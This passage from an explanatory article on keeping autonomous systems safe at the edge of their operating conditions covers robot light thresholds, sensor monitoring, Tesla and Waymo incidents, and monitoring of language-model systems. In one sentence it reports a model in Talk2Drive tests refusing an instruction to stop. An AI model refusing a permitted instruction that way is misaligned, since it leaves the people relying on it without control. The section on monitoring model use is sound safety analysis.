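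An obvious strategy is to hand control to a person, but this can be slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car. At 100 km/h, the car would travel nearly a kilometre in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and they lose skills they seldom use. They may take over when the system is behaving safely, or be unsure who is in control.

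Hospital A would have some of the same problems. Nurses who have relied on the assistant for a year may be out of practice when it switches off, and this may happen on the nights when unaided triage is hardest. Regular shifts without the assistant would keep them in practice.

The choice of strategy also depends on which risks people are prepared to accept. Car engineers usually make that judgement on behalf of passengers and other road users, who bear the risk, so Hawkins and colleagues want the basis for it documented and communicated.

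Finally, the developers have to demonstrate that the system carries out the strategy. The resulting argument has three claims: the system detects when it is leaving the ODM, its strategy keeps it sufficiently safe outside the ODM, and it stays safe while crossing the boundary. SACE covers only work done before deployment, so the operator still needs a way to check these claims during operation.

### The delivery robot in the dark

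Osborne and Hawkins add a reduced operational domain model, a set of conditions in which the system can continue safely with restrictions instead of stopping. They took the idea from work by Colwell and colleagues on vehicles with degraded equipment and extended it to changes in the surroundings. A monitor then has to distinguish between normal, reduced and unsafe operation.

In their example, the light around a robot falls to 11 lux or less, far dimmer than a normal office. If the lamps that illuminate the area ahead have failed and the infrared camera fails too, the robot is effectively blind. It therefore has to monitor the light level, the lamps and the camera. Osborne and Hawkins don't set out every combination, but a developer might fill in the table like this:

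| Light level | Lamps and infrared camera | Mode | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 11 lux | both work | normal | normal speed |
| above 11 lux | either has failed | reduced | avoid routes that may be dark |
| 11 lux or less | at least one works | reduced | slow down |
| 11 lux or less | both have failed | unsafe | stop |

A second check has to confirm that the robot has slowed down, because the command may have no effect. Osborne and Hawkins suggest that a robot in an unsafe state might move to where it causes the least obstruction. A blind robot can hardly do that safely, so it would be better to move it out of the way when the first device fails.

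The light may also hover around the limit, for example as clouds pass a window. Suppose successive readings are 13, 10, 12, 9, 14, 10 and 16 lux. With a single threshold at 11, the robot changes speed six times. If it slows at 11 but returns to normal speed only at 15, it changes speed twice. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. Osborne and Hawkins require such a gap but give no threshold for returning to normal speed, so the 15 is invented.

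The drawback of the gap is that once the robot has slowed down, it will stay slow in a corridor lit at a steady 14 lux, even though it would have entered the same corridor at full speed from a brighter room. The entry threshold also needs a margin for measurement error. If the light meter can read 2 lux too high, the robot should slow down at a reading of 13.

### Monitoring the lens or the rain

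Osborne and Hawkins apply their point about moisture to monitoring too, arguing that the robot should check for an obscured lens or a loss of grip rather than for rain. Mud or a fingerprint can also cover a lens, and light rain may leave it clear. They add that existing technology can reliably detect an obscured sensor, but nobody can reliably forecast rain for an exact spot.

A US investigation suggests that detecting poor visibility is difficult. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, FSD didn't detect that its view was impaired, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update to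 the detection system might have affected three of the nine.

NHTSA has not made a final finding on these concerns, and in March 2026 it moved to a fuller engineering analysis. On the available evidence, the problem was a gap in detection. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Any developer whose assurance case depends on a similar handover should include the same information.

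Monitoring the cause is still useful for planning. A lens monitor reacts only once the lens is dirty, by which time the car may already be on a fast road. A fleet operator can use a forecast to keep cars at the depot, and use the lens monitor to protect cars that are already out.

### Limits that a sensor cannot check

Many conditions in a context statement concern people, and a system may have only indirect signs of them.

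| Limit | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Light, grip, a clear lens | a sensor | sensor errors and delays |
| Permitted roads | position and a map | roadworks that are not on the map |
| An approved model version | the version number | a change that the supplier made without renumbering |
| Adult patients with vital signs recorded | fields in the patient's record | wrong entries |
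| Three minutes of a nurse's time | timestamps | whether the nurse was reading or attending to somebody else |
| Enough nurses on duty | the staff rota | an emergency in another bay |
| The user's purpose | a stated reason or the user's job | a false reason, or a second purpose |

The user's purpose is the hardest of these to check. A nurse and a poisoner could type the same question about a lethal dose.

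When no sensor can check a limit, the author can assign the check to a named person, such as a charge nurse who switches the assistant off when staff are short. Otherwise, the developers can change the system so that the limit no longer matters, or the author can remove the claim that depends on the limit.

### Language-model systems

Developers of language-model systems have three main ways to detect or prevent use outside the context. Each can support a different kind of claim.

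**Access limits** control who can use the model and what it can do. A login can show that an account belongs to a trained nurse, but not that the nurse is the one typing. Limits on tools are stronger because they work regardless of what the user intends. If the triage assistant has no permission to change the queue, a strange note can't make it do so.

**Usage monitoring** shows what people and models have done. It could reveal that RobotCorp's finance department is reconciling invoices with an agent approved for writing code. Patterns across many requests can reveal a use that no single request would. But log-based monitoring often detects a problem after the harm has occurred, so it can support a claim about how soon somebody will intervene, but not a claim that misuse won't occur.

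**Detection of unusual inputs** compares each input with the data developers used to test the system. It may catch a note in an unfamiliar language or with half its fields missing. It would probably have missed the note that read "nausea, tired" for the woman having a heart attack, because many harmless notes look the same. A summary of an interpreted interview can also look like any other note, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that an input is within the context. An alarm shows only that the input is unusual, and the system's answer may still be correct.

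False alarms can overwhelm the people who review them. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are outside its permitted uses. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Reviewing all 1,089 at two minutes each would take about 36 hours a day.

These figures for the monitor are invented. A real case should give the monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate, measured on the service's own requests, and show that there are enough reviewers.

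The system's response to leaving its context needs as much thought as the detection. Refusing can be dangerous, as when a model in the Talk2Drive tests refused an instruction to stop. An agent that halts halfway through a payment or a software update may leave things worse than if it had finished. Its minimum-risk strategy might be to undo its last step and then wait for a person.

### The San Francisco power cut

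On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some of the city's driverless taxis stopped in the road. The taxi company and the city's transport agency each filed a detailed account with the California Public Utilities Commission. Both have an interest in the outcome, and neither account is an official finding. A commission spokesperson said at the time that the commission was looking into the outage, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

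According to Waymo (2026), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff and wait for them to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. The company also said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

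The city's account shows the possible effects of the remaining delays. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA acknowledges that it is difficult to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

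This was mainly a gap in the response, since the description covered dark traffic lights and the cars generally recognised them. The fallback of stopping and asking a person failed because too many cars used it at once. Waiting briefly at a junction may be low-risk for one car, but not for hundreds that share the same remote staff.

The description also had a gap at the fleet level. Waymo could have specified how many requests its staff could answer in time, and withdrawn cars before reaching that limit. An author who followed SACE might miss this too, because the guidance covers individual systems and doesn't explicitly consider several working together.

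Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. This removes some human checks, so the assurance case now needs evidence that the cars cross dark junctions safely without them.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new state rules that require companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or avoid. Part of the boundary can therefore change during a trip, and the cars must receive and act on the change.

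### Floods and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The gap was in the car's response to the hazard, because slowing down was not enough to make it safe to continue.

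While it worked on a permanent fix, Waymo narrowed the cars' approved scope of operation with weather-related controls and map changes. About a month later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). The narrower scope had apparently not kept every car out of flooded areas.

Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones around Phoenix six times in April, and seven cars did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons. The cars may have failed to recognise the zone, which would be a gap in detection, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which would be a gap in the response.

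Waymo took its cars off freeways in several cities in May, but the problem recurred after they returned. In November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles determined that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them starting 11 November, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collision (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

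Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The freeway ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. This ban should be easier to enforce than one on construction zones, because the map shows freeways but may not show a new line of cones.
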